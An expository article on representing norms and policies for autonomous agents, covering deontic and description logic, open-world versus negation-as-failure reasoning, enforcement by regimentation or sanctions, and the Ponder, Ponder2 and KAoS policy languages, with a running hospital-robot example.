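# Encoding norms and policies in autonomous agents: policy languages, description logic and norm compliance

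## Norms, policies and description logic

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Like people, such agents operate under rules such as traffic law, hospital procedure, access rights on a file server and the custom of queuing. A *norm* is any rule that states what agents may, must or must not do, whether it comes from law, social custom or an organisation. A *policy* here means a norm that governs the components of a system and is written in a machine-readable language. Research on writing policies and getting agents to follow them draws on philosophical logic, computer network management and the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data in a form that programs can reason about. The first general policy languages, including Ponder, KAoS and Rei, appeared around 2000. More recent work deals with agents that weigh norms against their goals,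 learn while subject to them, or receive them as instructions in ordinary language.

Suppose a hospital allows its delivery robot to enter a ward only with a nurse's approval. A new porter could follow that rule as worded, but a machine needs a representation of it that gives "ward", "enter", "nurse" and "approval" definite meanings. When the robot proposes to enter Ward 3, some component has to decide whether the rule allows this. The hospital also has to check whether the rule conflicts with others, such as one that obliges the robot to bring blood to any ward within five minutes of an emergency call. Finally, something has to enforce the decision, either by keeping the door shut or by responding if the robot enters without permission.

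Policy rules often conflict because they overlap. In *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) describe a company with one policy for all employees and another for managers, so a manager's request falls under both. They therefore ask that a policy language map each request to one unambiguous action and let policy writers specify an order or priority among rules.

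### Permission, prohibition, obligation and waiver

Most policy languages sort norms into four kinds. *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, Kagal, Finin and Joshi's paper on Rei, defines all four and gives an example of each.

- A **permission** (Rei's term is "right") allows an agent to perform an action. Every employee of a university may use a certain printer.
- A **prohibition** bars an agent from an action. Students may not use the faculty printer.
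- An **obligation** requires an action, usually once some condition holds. Employees must display their badges while at work.
- A **dispensation** waives an existing obligation. John no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife has remarried.

Permissions and prohibitions are called positive and negative *authorizations*. They determine whether an agent may do something it wants to do. An obligation requires an action whether or not the agent had planned to perform it. Permissions and dispensations are easy to confuse because both relax the rules, but a permission allows an agent to act, while a dispensation allows it to leave a required action undone. For example, a dispensation from the five-minute blood delivery allows a robot to stay where it is but does not give it the right to enter anywhere.

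The hospital's sentence contains two authorizations, a permission to enter with approval and a prohibition on entering without it. A policy author has to notice both, because some languages accept the permission alone and leave the prohibition to a default setting. Logicians also distinguish regulative norms, which direct behaviour, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn under norms, uses both. The hospital's sentence is regulative, but it depends on a constitutive norm that a tap on a tablet by a registered nurse counts as approval. Without that norm, the robot cannot tell whether the regulative norm is satisfied.

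### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and related notions. Georg Henrik von Wright founded it in its modern form in 1951, and the system that most later work takes as its benchmark is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out in full. It adds to ordinary propositional logic a single operator, O, where O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". The other notions follow by definition:

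- p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory: P(p) = ¬O(¬p).
- p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: F(p) = O(¬p).
- p is omissible when it is not obligatory: ¬O(p).

Two axioms and a rule govern the obligation operator O. By the first axiom, O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)), if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if the robot ought to deliver the blood, and it ought to be the case that if it does so it logs the delivery, then it ought to log the delivery. By the second, O(p) → ¬O(¬p), nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory, which logicians accept mostly as a technical convenience.

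O is defined in terms of possible worlds. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. A proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. The logic assumes that at least one acceptable world always exists. The second axiom follows because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that acceptable world, which is impossible.

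In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true. Deontic logic omits the counterpart of this principle, O(p) → p, because it would mean that every obligation is met, and obligations can be violated.

Standard deontic logic has some awkward features for building policy systems, most plainly in how it handles conflict. When an emergency call comes from Ward 3 and no nurse has approved the robot's entry, the hospital's two rules yield O(enter) and O(¬enter). Standard deontic logic treats that pair as a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. The logic can therefore be used to detect the conflict but not to resolve it. Real collections of policies have many authors and routinely contain such conflicts, so policy languages add ways to rank rules. Waivers raise a similar difficulty. Adding ¬O(p) as a dispensation from O(p) creates a contradiction,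 whereas in Rei the obligation and the dispensation can coexist, and the dispensation prevails. The logic also deals poorly with duties that arise from the breach of another duty, a problem known as Chisholm's paradox.

By the definitions above, whatever is not forbidden is permissible, but a written policy may not mention an action at all. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) works with AOPL (Authorization and Obligation Policy Language), a language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published in 2008 and that allows for such omissions. An elementary action is strongly compliant if the policy explicitly permits it, non-compliant if the policy explicitly denies permission, and underspecified if the policy does neither. A cautious agent can then prefer strongly compliant actions to underspecified ones, a preference that standard deontic logic cannot express.

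AOPL also drops the equivalence in standard deontic logic between "not permitted to enter" and "obliged not to enter". A policy author who wants the equivalence must add two rules. Without them, a policy can imply that an agent has no permission to perform an action and also that it must perform that action in the same situation. Such clashes between policies of opposite sign are called *modality conflicts*. A subtler fault occurs when two default rules apply, one granting permission and one denying it, and the author has ranked neither above the other. The policy then supports two conflicting sets of conclusions, and the action fits none of the three categories. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a sign of a flaw in the policy's design, and their method assumes policies that are free of it.

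### Description logic and OWL

Deontic logic can represent "the robot enters Ward 3 without approval" as a single letter, p, but a policy system has to recognise that a particular event is an entry, that Ward 3 is a ward and that the person who tapped the tablet is a nurse. For this it needs an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of classes of things, properties that relate them, and the connections between classes and properties. Description logics are a family of logics for writing ontologies. The best-known language based on them is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium made a standard in 2004 and revised in 2009. Some earlier policy systems used its predecessor, DAML+OIL.

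Five lines are enough for the hospital:

```
HeadNurse     ⊑ Nurse
WardEntry     ≡ Entry ⊓ ∃into.Ward
ApprovedEntry ≡ WardEntry ⊓ ∃approvedBy.Nurse
Ward(ward3), HeadNurse(mara)
Entry(e17), into(e17, ward3), approvedBy(e17, mara)
```

The first line makes every head nurse a nurse. The second defines a ward entry as anything that is an entry and goes into some ward. The symbol ⊓ stands for intersection (membership of both classes), and ∃ introduces an *existential restriction*, which requires at least one value of the named property to belong to the named class. An approved entry, in the third line, is a ward entry with at least one nurse among its approvers. The last two lines describe individuals: a ward, a head nurse called Mara, and an event, e17, in which something entered Ward 3 with her approval.

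A program called a reasoner can now draw conclusions that nobody wrote down. *Instance checking* determines whether an individual belongs to a class. Event e17 is an entry into a ward, and Mara, who approved it, is a head nurse and therefore a nurse, so e17 is an approved entry. *Subsumption* checking determines whether every member of one class must belong to another. If the hospital later defines a class of ward entries approved by a head nurse, the reasoner automatically places it beneath ApprovedEntry, and a permission that covers approved entries also covers the new class.

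A second kind of restriction, the *universal* restriction, is written with ∀ and corresponds to "only". The class ∀approvedBy.Nurse contains everything whose approvers, if it has any, are all nurses. An entry that nobody approved therefore belongs to it, because it has no approvers who aren't nurses. The English rule is worded "only with a nurse's approval", so policy authors sometimes use the universal restriction by mistake, and a robot can then satisfy the rule by asking nobody. The correct choice is the existential restriction in the third line.

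OWL has no operator for "ought", so a policy designer describes a class of actions in OWL and attaches a label such as "permitted" or "obligatory" from outside the language. Description logics also deliberately restrict what an author can express so that reasoning remains decidable, meaning that some procedure answers every question correctly in a finite time. This restriction excludes general role-value maps, which require two properties of a thing to lead to the same value. A hospital would need such a map to require a robot to get approval from a nurse who works on the ward it is entering.

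### Unknown and false

The robot then proposes a second entry, e18, into Ward 3, with nothing on record about approval. Whether e18 is an approved entry depends on how the system treats missing information.

OWL makes the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement that does not follow from the known facts is unknown rather than false. A nurse may have approved e18 without the record having arrived yet, so the reasoner cannot classify e18 as either approved or unapproved. Similarly, although Mara is the only recorded approver of e17, the reasoner cannot conclude that all its approvers are nurses, because there may be others not on record. To allow that conclusion, the author would have to state that e17 has no other approvers.

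Logic programming languages such as Prolog usually treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes the rule that gives this approach its name, under which a program may infer "not P" if every possible attempt to prove P fails. If a Prolog program finds no approval of e18, it concludes that e18 has no approval. Clark justified the rule by assuming that a database is implicitly complete, so that its facts and rules about a relation fully define that relation. People read a railway timetable the same way when they assume that no train leaves at 3.15 because none is listed.

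For policies, the difference can determine whether the door opens. The hospital could write its rule in either of two ways, with the following outcomes when no approval is on record.

| Form of the rule | Open-world reasoner | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Allow approved entries, refuse all others | Refuses e18 | Refuses e18 |
| Forbid unapproved entries, allow all others | Allows e18 | Refuses e18 |

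In the second row, the open-world reasoner cannot prove that e18 lacks approval, so the prohibition never applies and the default lets the robot in. The first row gives the safer result only because "refuse all others" means refusing whatever the reasoner has failed to prove acceptable. This rule reintroduces negation as failure outside the logic, when the decision is made.

However, negation as failure is sometimes the less cautious choice. Suppose another rule lets the robot enter a room unless the patient there is infectious. If the laboratory has not yet entered the test result, a Prolog program cannot prove infection, so it treats the patient as not infectious and sends the robot in. An open-world reasoner would withhold permission. A policy author therefore has to check, for each rule, whether a missing fact would count for or against the action.

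The two treatments also differ in how they handle new information. Adding facts to an OWL ontology never removes a conclusion. Under negation as failure, a late record of approval overturns the earlier finding that e18 had none. This suits rules with exceptions, but it means that new data can reverse a verdict.

The same choice can be implicit in a definition of violation. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, an agent violates an obligation to bring about p if the obligation's condition holds and p does not follow from the knowledge base. It violates a prohibition on p if p does follow. Missing information therefore counts against the agent under an obligation but not under a prohibition. A robot that delivered the blood but left no record has violated its obligation, while a robot that entered a forbidden room and left no record has not violated the prohibition.

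In description logic, the term "open world" concerns facts that nobody has recorded, but a few authors use it in another sense. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, apply it to a language in which an agent may do whatever no norm mentions. The two assumptions are independent, so a system can permit or forbid actions that no norm mentions, whichever way it treats unrecorded facts.

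### Deciding and enforcing

Designers commonly use one component to decide whether an action is allowed and another to enforce the decision. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin named these components in their framework for routers that grant or refuse requests for network capacity. The *policy enforcement point* sits on the device where the action happens, while the *policy decision point* may sit on a distant server. When a request arrives, the enforcement point describes it in a message to the decision point, which consults the policies and returns a decision. The enforcement point then accepts or denies the request accordingly.

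In the hospital, the lock on the ward door could be the enforcement point and a central server the decision point. One server can then serve doors, lifts and medicine cabinets of different makes, and the hospital can change its policy without changing any lock. The framework of Yavatkar and colleagues requires the enforcement point to consult the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can avoid control by leaving the information out. It allows a local decision point to give a first answer, with the remote one as final authority. The decision point may also change an earlier decision, as it would have to if the nurse withdrew her approval while the robot was on its way. The design must also provide for a broken connection between the enforcement point and the decision point, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether a door that cannot reach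 the server stays shut.

This exchange of request and answer suits authorizations better than obligations, because a robot that neglects its blood delivery sends no request to refuse. Some component has to watch for the event that triggers the obligation and then for the required action. In Rei, as Kagal and colleagues describe it, a monitoring service reports events to the policy engine, which works out which obligations agents have fulfilled and which remain open. The agent decides whether to fulfil an open obligation, and can compare the stated effects of fulfilling it with those of failing to.

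### Regimentation and sanctions

The hospital can enforce its rule with a locked door or a fine. The locked door is an example of *regimentation*, which makes violation impossible. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimenting a norm as making some paths in a transition system inaccessible. A transition system is a map of the states a system can be in, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. The alternative is to leave those paths open, detect violations and respond to them with *sanctions*, such as the fine.

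Regimentation makes a norm work like a physical constraint. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that an agent that breaks a norm is in a possible state and may be penalized, whereas breaking a physical constraint would put it in a state that its environment does not allow. In terms of deontic logic, O(p) → p is true by construction in a regimented system.

Regimentation is attractive where a single breach would be intolerable, but there are serious objections to it. *Governing Governance* (2017) mentions two. First, someone must be able to install the hard constraint, by programming the agent directly or by building a barrier, and this may not be feasible in a system whose agents have many owners. Second, regimentation makes no allowance for circumstances in which an agent ought to break the rule, such as an emergency that justifies speeding. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*,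 Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) develop the second objection. They argue that a designer can list the permissible actions for a limited, predictable environment, but the real world produces situations that nobody listed, and a regimented agent cannot adapt to them. They add, following earlier authors, that rules which agents cannot break are arguably not norms and resemble the rules of a game.

The last argument carries little weight in the hospital. Patients benefit from a door that stays shut whether or not its lock counts as a norm, and Bench-Capon and Modgil grant that for machines conformity with the law may be enough. The argument from unforeseen situations is much stronger. A robot carrying blood for a dying patient might be locked out because every nurse on the ward is at the bedside. It would be complying with the rule in a case where the rule's author would want it to break the rule.

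Sanctions leave room for such cases, but they require more components. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a railway, where passengers ought to buy a ticket before boarding. A second norm fines anyone who boards without one, and if the passenger refuses to pay, the guard should remove them from the train. Yan and colleagues adopt a model that divides the work among five functions. A detector notices actions that the norms regulate, an evaluator judges whether each one complies and selects any sanction, and an executor applies it. A controller then checks whether the sanction changed behaviour, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions based on the results. In the programming language that Yan and colleagues propose, an agent named Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails, the program creates a fine unless she is in an emergency, an exception that a lock could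 not make. The fine can trigger another norm, which gives a second agent, Bob, two seconds to apply it or face removal from the system.

A sanction also has to matter to the agent. A fine influences a robot's conduct only if the designer has made the robot's planner take account of it, or if some person or firm behind the robot has to pay. Tummala and Inclezan build penalties into the planner. In their simulated city, a self-driving agent incurs one to three penalty points for each violation, such as two for rolling over a stop sign and three for failing to stop for pedestrians. An earlier version of the system had an emergency mode that ignored policies and looked for the shortest plan, so it ranked a route through pedestrians equal to any other route with the same number of steps. With penalties, the agent can still break a rule when no compliant plan reaches the goal, but it looks for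 the plan with the fewest penalty points. The scale is only an illustration, and Tummala and Inclezan leave the real values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation. Those values matter a great deal, because an agent of this kind will accept a penalty if the goal is worth enough. In a model by Moser Fagundes and others that Yan and colleagues describe, a self-interested agent weighs the severity of a sanction against the probability that anyone will detect the violation, so a heavy fine with poor monitoring may deter less than a light one with good monitoring.

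*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between regimentation and sanctions as a decision about a system's architecture. Software already checks building designs against regulations, but only once, before construction. Agents that make decisions in a building every day need continuous checks on their actions. A single system can use both regimentation and sanctions. The hospital might lock the robot out of the pharmacy but leave the ward doors open to it, record every entry, and penalize any that was neither approved by a nurse nor justified by an emergency.

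## Ponder: policies for distributed systems

A large company's network may have millions of users, files and machines, and its managers change the rules about them more often than they can practically rewrite software. Researchers at Imperial College London worked on this problem through the 1990s and developed a language called Ponder. In *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, Damianou, Dulay and colleagues (2000) treat a policy as a rule that settles a choice in how a system behaves, and they keep such rules separate from the code that carries them out.

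If a login program contains the rule that three failed attempts lock an account, a programmer who wants to change three to five has to edit the program and reinstall it on every machine. If the program consults a separate rule, an administrator can change the rule alone while the system keeps running. Administrators could also send new code to the machines, as scripts or mobile programs. Damianou, Bandara and colleagues (2002) note in *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* that mobile code raises security concerns and that many researchers therefore prefer rules. Unlike new code, a policy can only select among operations that a device already has.

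### Domains and methods

Ponder treats the things it manages as objects, each with an interface that lists the *methods* other objects can call. For example, a user account might have a `disable()` method. The *subject* of a policy is the person or program that makes the call, and the *target* is the object that receives it. A policy can control access to individual methods, but not to anything smaller.

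Policies usually apply to *domains* rather than individual objects. A domain groups objects by location, type, department or any other scheme administrators choose. Domains nest like folders, so `/testEngineers/trainee` lies inside `/testEngineers`. The Imperial group built them on LDAP, a standard directory protocol. Policy authors can combine two domains with `+`, remove one from another with `-`, or keep only the objects they share with `^`. When an administrator adds a new trainee to the trainee domain, every policy about trainees covers her immediately.

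### Permitting, forbidding and delegating

Ponder writes positive authorizations as `auth+` and negative ones as `auth-`. The comments after the slashes explain each line.

```
inst auth+ switchPolicyOps {             // a permission
  subject  /NetworkAdmin;                // who may act
  target   <PolicyT> /Nregion/switches;  // on which objects
  action   load(), remove(), enable(), disable();
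}

inst auth- testRouters {                 // a prohibition
  subject  /testEngineers/trainee;
  target   <routerT> /routers;
  action   performance_test();
}
```

The keyword `inst` creates a single policy. An author who needs many similar policies uses `type` instead, which defines a template with blanks for the subject, target or other parts. The names in angle brackets specify what kind of object the target must be. In the first policy, the targets are other policies, which Ponder stores in domains like other objects, so this policy determines which administrators may change the rules for the switches. The second policy stops trainees from running performance tests on routers. An access control component on the target's machine enforces each policy.

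Damianou and colleagues acknowledge that negative authorizations complicate enforcement, but they keep them in Ponder because administrators naturally state rules as both permissions and prohibitions, and because a prohibition is a convenient way to suspend someone's rights temporarily.

A permission can also include a *filter*, which changes the information going into or coming out of a method. For example, a location service might show colleagues which room a person is in but show outsiders only whether she is at work. Here the system has to run the method before it can decide how much of the result to release. Filters therefore do not fit the usual arrangement, in which a decision point returns a decision before anything happens.

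The third access control policy, `deleg+`, governs the temporary transfer of rights:

```
inst deleg+ (switchPolicyOps) delegSwitchOps {
  grantee  /DomainAdmin;              // who may receive the rights
  action   enable(), disable();       // two of the original four
  target   /Nregion/switches/typeA;   // part of the original target
  valid    time.duration(24);         // hours
}
```

Network administrators hold four rights under `switchPolicyOps`, and this policy lets them delegate two of those rights for one type of switch. To do so, a network administrator must call the `delegate` method. Trusted components then create a second authorization with the domain administrator as its subject. The `valid` clause limits that authorization to 24 hours, after which the system must revoke it. A delegation policy's author can only narrow the original permission, so nobody can use such a policy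 to pass on more rights than they have. A `deleg-` policy forbids delegation.

### Refraining

A `refrain` policy has the same syntax as `auth-` and also prohibits a subject from doing something, but a different party enforces it.

```
inst refrain testingRes {
  subject  s = /test-engineers;
  target   /analysts + /developers;
  action   discloseTestResults();
  when     s.testing_sequence = "in-progress";
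}
```

Test engineers must not disclose results to analysts or developers while testing is under way. An `auth-` policy would require the analysts' and developers' machines to reject the results, but analysts and developers would probably be glad to have them. Ponder therefore enforces the restriction on the side of the subject (the test engineers) rather than the target (the analysts and developers).

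A `refrain` policy works only if the component acting for the subject, such as the test engineer, applies it faithfully, whereas an access controller on a router stops a trainee whatever the trainee's software does. For an autonomous agent, a `refrain` policy suits cases where the harm falls on someone other than the recipient. For example, a hospital robot that must not pass patient records to an insurer has to apply the policy itself, because the insurer's computer will not reject the records.

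### From the third failed login to the disabled account

Obligation policies respond to events. The `on` clause names the trigger and the `do` clause lists what the subject must then do.

```
inst oblig loginFailure {
  subject      s = /NRegion/SecAdmin;             // who must act
  on           3*loginfail(userid);               // the trigger
  target       <userT> t = /NRegion/users ^ {userid};
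  do           t.disable() -> s.log(userid);      // "->" means "then"
}
```

Suppose an employee with the user name kim keeps mistyping her password.

1. A monitoring service reports each failure as a `loginfail` event that carries the name kim.
2. The expression `3*loginfail(userid)` matches three consecutive failures with the same name. Kim's third failure triggers the policy, and `userid` now stands for kim.
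3. The target expression takes the domain of all users in the region and keeps only what it shares with the set {kim}, which leaves one account.
4. The security administrator, which may be a person or a program, calls `disable()` on that account.
5. The administrator then records the name in a log. Because `log` is a method of the subject, this step involves no target.

An optional `catch` clause specifies what to do if these actions fail, and a `when` clause can restrict the policy to certain hours or conditions.

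A separate `auth+` policy must permit the security administrator to disable accounts, even though the obligation already requires this, because the access controller guarding the account checks the call like any other. Damianou and colleagues hold that authorization and obligation have to be separate, and they reject the definition of permission that makes whatever is obligatory also permissible in standard deontic logic. They also object that deontic logic uses impersonal statements such as "it ought to be that the account is disabled", when an administrator needs to know who must act on what.

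Large organisations need a way to group such policies. Ponder's *role* collects all the policies that share a subject domain, such as those for a ward nurse, so that a new nurse takes on the whole set when she joins the domain. A *relationship* holds the duties that roles owe each other, such as a secretary's duty to mail the project manager a report every Monday. A *management structure* combines roles and relationships into a pattern for a unit such as a bank branch, which the bank can reuse for every branch.

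### Two kinds of conflict

Objects usually belong to several domains, so policies written for different domains apply to the same object. Lupu and Sloman (1997) argue in *Conflict analysis for management policies* that preventing these overlaps is neither possible nor desirable, and they distinguish two kinds of conflict that can result.

A policy that permits all test engineers to run performance tests would create a modality conflict with the ban on trainees. A set of Imperial College slides, *Modality Conflicts*, lists three such combinations: a duty to act with a duty not to act, a permission with a prohibition, and a duty to act with a prohibition. A program can find all three by checking whether policies overlap in subject, target and action, without understanding what the policies are about. A permission and a duty not to act do not conflict, since the agent can satisfy both by doing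 nothing. Ponder's `refrain` policies rely on this.

The Imperial group at first used "negative obligation" to mean a duty not to act, whereas KAoS uses the term for a waiver of a duty. Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003), in *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning*, equate Rei's dispensations with negative obligations in both KAoS and Ponder. This is wrong for Ponder, which has no policy type that waives a duty.

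An order of precedence can settle many modality conflicts automatically. Another slide, *Precedence*, compares two such orders. If negative policies always take precedence, an administrator can revoke access reliably but can never make a positive exception to a ban. If the more specific policy takes precedence, the ban on trainees overrides the general permission for engineers, which is probably what whoever wrote it intended. But when an administrator bars a whole department during a security breach, older permissions for particular teams stay in force. The Imperial software at that stage implemented only precedence by specificity, although, according to the slide, revocation requires negative policies to take precedence.

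Application-specific conflicts arise between policies of the same sign. Lupu and Sloman give the example of two policies that permit the same manager to approve payments and to sign cheques. Each is harmless alone, but together they let one person pay out money unchecked, which violates the accounting principle of separation of duties. A search for opposite signs will not find this conflict because both policies are permissions. Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues study conflicts between policies that manage resources in networks offering several grades of service. Two such policies might together guarantee more bandwidth than a link can carry.

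Catching these conflicts requires stating the principle explicitly, which Ponder's *meta-policies* do in a subset of the Object Constraint Language, a notation for stating conditions on objects. One meta-policy looks for pairs of policies that have subjects in common, where one policy permits submitting a budget and the other permits approving it. If it finds any, it raises an exception and passes along the conflicting policies. Another looks for any policy that authorizes a manager to retract policies of which that manager is the subject. This check is an obvious safeguard for autonomous agents, since restrictions don't bind an agent that can delete them.

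The budget rule prevents anyone from holding both rights. A firm with few accountants may prefer to give everyone both rights and prevent only their misuse. Damianou and colleagues do this for cheques with an ordinary condition on the permission, `when s.id <> t.issuerID`, which lets an accountant approve payment of any cheque except one he or she issued. The condition works only if each cheque records its issuer.

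### Finding the circumstances of a conflict

Overlap proves only that a conflict is possible. Suppose the company forbids the security administrator from disabling the accounts of on-call engineers. This prohibition overlaps with `loginFailure`, but the two conflict only if an engineer fails to log in three times while on call. Whether that can happen depends on how the system changes over time, which the policies do not describe.

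Arosha Bandara and colleagues at Imperial addressed this by translating policies into the *event calculus*, a logic of events and their effects. Its basic facts, called *fluents*, are true at some times and false at others. An event can initiate or terminate a fluent, and once initiated, a fluent holds until some event terminates it. In simplified notation, the example becomes:

```
startShift(u)  initiates   onCall(u)
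endShift(u)    terminates  onCall(u)

forbidden(SecAdmin, disable(u)) at t  if  onCall(u) holds at t
obliged(SecAdmin, disable(u)) at t    if  u fails a third time running at t
conflict(u) at t                      if  both of these hold at t
```

Given a record of past events, a program can deduce whether a conflict occurred. *Abductive* reasoning instead starts from a conclusion, here `conflict(u) at t`, and looks for events that would make it true. For the obligation to hold, the user must have mistyped the password three times in a row, the last time at t. For the prohibition to hold, the same user must have started a shift before t and not yet ended it. The program therefore returns a sequence of events in which an engineer comes on call and then mistypes her password three times.

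That answer is more useful to an administrator than a warning that two policies overlap. She might add a condition to `loginFailure` that exempts engineers on call, or decide that a possible break-in matters more than their convenience. If a complete search finds no such sequence, the conflict cannot arise in the system as described. But if the description omits shift swaps, the program could miss a conflict that they cause. In *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, Craven, Lobo and colleagues later developed a more general framework that combines authorization and obligation policies with a model of the system's changing behaviour.

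### Deployment and its limits

A compiler translates Ponder's authorizations into forms that existing platforms can use. In 2000 the Imperial group was writing translators from Ponder to firewall rules, Windows security templates and Java security policies, so that the same policy could be used on all three platforms.

Ponder does much of its checking at compile time. An administrator can enable or disable a stored policy, but adding a new type of policy requires defining it and running the compiler again. This is a burden in a system whose agents and tasks keep changing. KAoS, by contrast, aims to let administrators change policies while the system runs.

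The 2000 version of Ponder also has no statement that sets a default for actions that no policy mentions. The hospital would have to forbid unapproved entry in a separate `auth-` policy or rely on the underlying platform's default.

Ponder is also limited by its use of methods as the unit of control. It treats a method as a name on an interface and has no way to relate general actions to specific ones. If a printer offers `print()` and `printColour()`, a ban on the first does not extend to the second, even though colour printing is a kind of printing. The policy author has to list both methods and update the list when a new printer adds a third. KAoS avoids this because its ontology can define colour printing as a subclass of printing, so a ban on printing covers both by subsumption.

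Tonti and colleagues, most of whom worked at the institute that developed KAoS, credit Ponder's developers with pioneering many of the ideas in KAoS and Rei, but argue that policy languages with richer semantics reduce human error and make policies easier to analyse. *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages* (De Coi and Olmedilla, 2008) describes their comparison as more of an argument for ontology-based systems. Ponder's designers avoided languages based on formal logic because they considered them unintuitive, hard to map onto real access control mechanisms and dependent on a strong mathematical background. A network administrator can read `loginFailure` after a few minutes' instruction, but few could learn to read the equivalent ontology as quickly.

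### Ponder2

The first Ponder was designed for large enterprises, which could be expected to run central directories, but a heart monitor worn by a patient has no such support. In *Ponder2*, Twidle, Lupu and colleagues (2009) criticise existing policy frameworks for depending on central infrastructure, and present a replacement that can run on a single device, a network of devices worn by one person or a large distributed system. Users configure and control it with PonderTalk, a language modelled on Smalltalk. Ponder2 is part of a broader programme, described in *Autonomous Pervasive Systems and the Policy Challenges of a Small World* (2007), that builds such systems from "self-managed cells" governed by policies.

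Zhao, Lobo and Bellovin, in *An Algebra for Integration and Analysis of Ponder2 Policies*, show how compact the policies have become. One line, `auth+ /sensor/temperature → /pda.reportTemp()`, permits temperature sensors to report to a handheld computer. Another activates an oxygen sensor when a patient's heart rate reaches a threshold. Ponder2 also adds the missing default. An administrator can choose `ALL+` to permit whatever no policy mentions, or `ALL-` to forbid it.

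The default can decide conflicts as well as omissions. In the algebra of Zhao and colleagues, a policy may permit an action, forbid it or not apply to it, and a permitted action may also be obligatory. When one policy permits an action and another forbids it, their sum leaves the action undecided. An administrator can give either policy priority or let the default decide. With `ALL+` as the default, the action is permitted despite the prohibition, but any obligation to perform it is lost. If one policy obliges a robot to enter a ward and another forbids it to, the robot may enter but does not have to. With `ALL-`, it must stay out.

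With three policies, the result can depend on the order in which they are combined. Suppose two permit an action and one forbids it. Combining the two permissions first and then adding the prohibition gives no decision. Combining one permission with the prohibition first also gives no decision, but adding the second permission then permits the action, because it counts as the only verdict. So even if an administrator chose `ALL-` for safety, the order could determine whether the robot is let in.

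## KAoS: policies as classes of actions

KAoS policies control classes of actions, which an ontology arranges from the general to the specific, whereas Ponder policies control individual methods, so a ban on printing does not cover colour printing unless someone lists both. Work on KAoS began in the mid-1990s, and much of the later development took place at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) describe the independence of software agents as both a boon and a danger, because an unsupervised agent that is buggy or malicious can do severe damage. They wanted policies that hold across many kinds of software and that administrators can change while the agents are running.

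### A policy type and an action class

Every KAoS policy is either an authorization or an obligation, and each kind can be positive or negative. A negative obligation waives a requirement. The `controls` property links a policy to its *action class*, the class of all actions that the policy governs. Other properties record the policy's priority, when it was last updated and where the system should enforce it.

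An authorization puts its conditions on who acts, on what and where in the definition of an action class rather than in an if-then rule, and it applies to any action that belongs to that class. An obligation also needs a trigger, which the policy author describes in much the same way as the action.

Suppose a military headquarters allows its members to send encrypted messages to outsiders. In description logic, the policy looks like this:

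```
HQOutbound ≡ EncryptedMessage
             ⊓ ∀performedBy.HQMember
             ⊓ ∀hasDestination.Outsider

PositiveAuthorization(p1)
controls(p1, HQOutbound)
priority(p1, 5)
```

The first statement defines a class of encrypted messages whose senders are all members of the headquarters and whose recipients are all outsiders. The other lines make p1 a permission for that class. The reasoner treats "PositiveAuthorization" as only a name, and KAoS's own software turns membership of the class into permission to act.

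The definition needs the sign ≡, which makes the listed conditions jointly sufficient as well as necessary. Uszok and colleagues printed a related policy in 2003, a ban on unencrypted messages from the headquarters of Arabello, a fictional country, to anyone outside it. They described its action class with three weaker statements:

```
P1Action ⊑ UnencryptedMessage
P1Action ⊑ ∀performedBy.HQMember
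P1Action ⊑ ∀hasDestination.Outsider
```

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Anything in P1Action is an unencrypted message from the headquarters to outsiders, but such a message need not be in P1Action. A reasoner that relied on these statements would never classify a message as a P1Action, so the ban would never apply. It could still prove that P1Action shares no members with another class, but it could not prove that P1Action contains another class unless someone stated that separately.

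*Dynamic policy enforcement in JBI information management services*, by Donnelly, Madden and colleagues, includes a later version of the Arabello policy that fixes the fault by defining the class as an intersection of the three conditions. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (2008) that KAoS uses intersections to reach definite decisions despite OWL's open-world assumption.

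An intersection removes only part of the difficulty. As with Mara's approval of e17, an OWL reasoner cannot conclude from one recorded recipient that *all* of a message's recipients are outsiders. KAoS avoids this problem when deciding on a particular action because it tests the listed values directly instead of using a full OWL reasoner.

### Checking two policies for conflict

KAoS checks each new policy against the existing ones. It looks for the modality conflicts already familiar from Ponder, except that a waiver takes the place of a duty not to act. Suppose another administrator bans all messages to Gao, a second fictional country:

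```
ToGao ≡ Message ⊓ ∀hasDestination.GaoAgent

NegativeAuthorization(p2)
controls(p2, ToGao)
priority(p2, 5)
```

The check has three steps.

1. **Opposite signs.** Policy p1 permits and p2 forbids, so they could conflict.
2. **Equal rank.** Both have priority 5, and the administrators have set no other rule that would put one above the other.
3. **Overlapping action classes.** The reasoner considers HQOutbound ⊓ ToGao, the class of encrypted messages from the headquarters to recipients who are both outsiders and agents of Gao. Nothing in the ontology says that this class must be empty, so KAoS reports a conflict.

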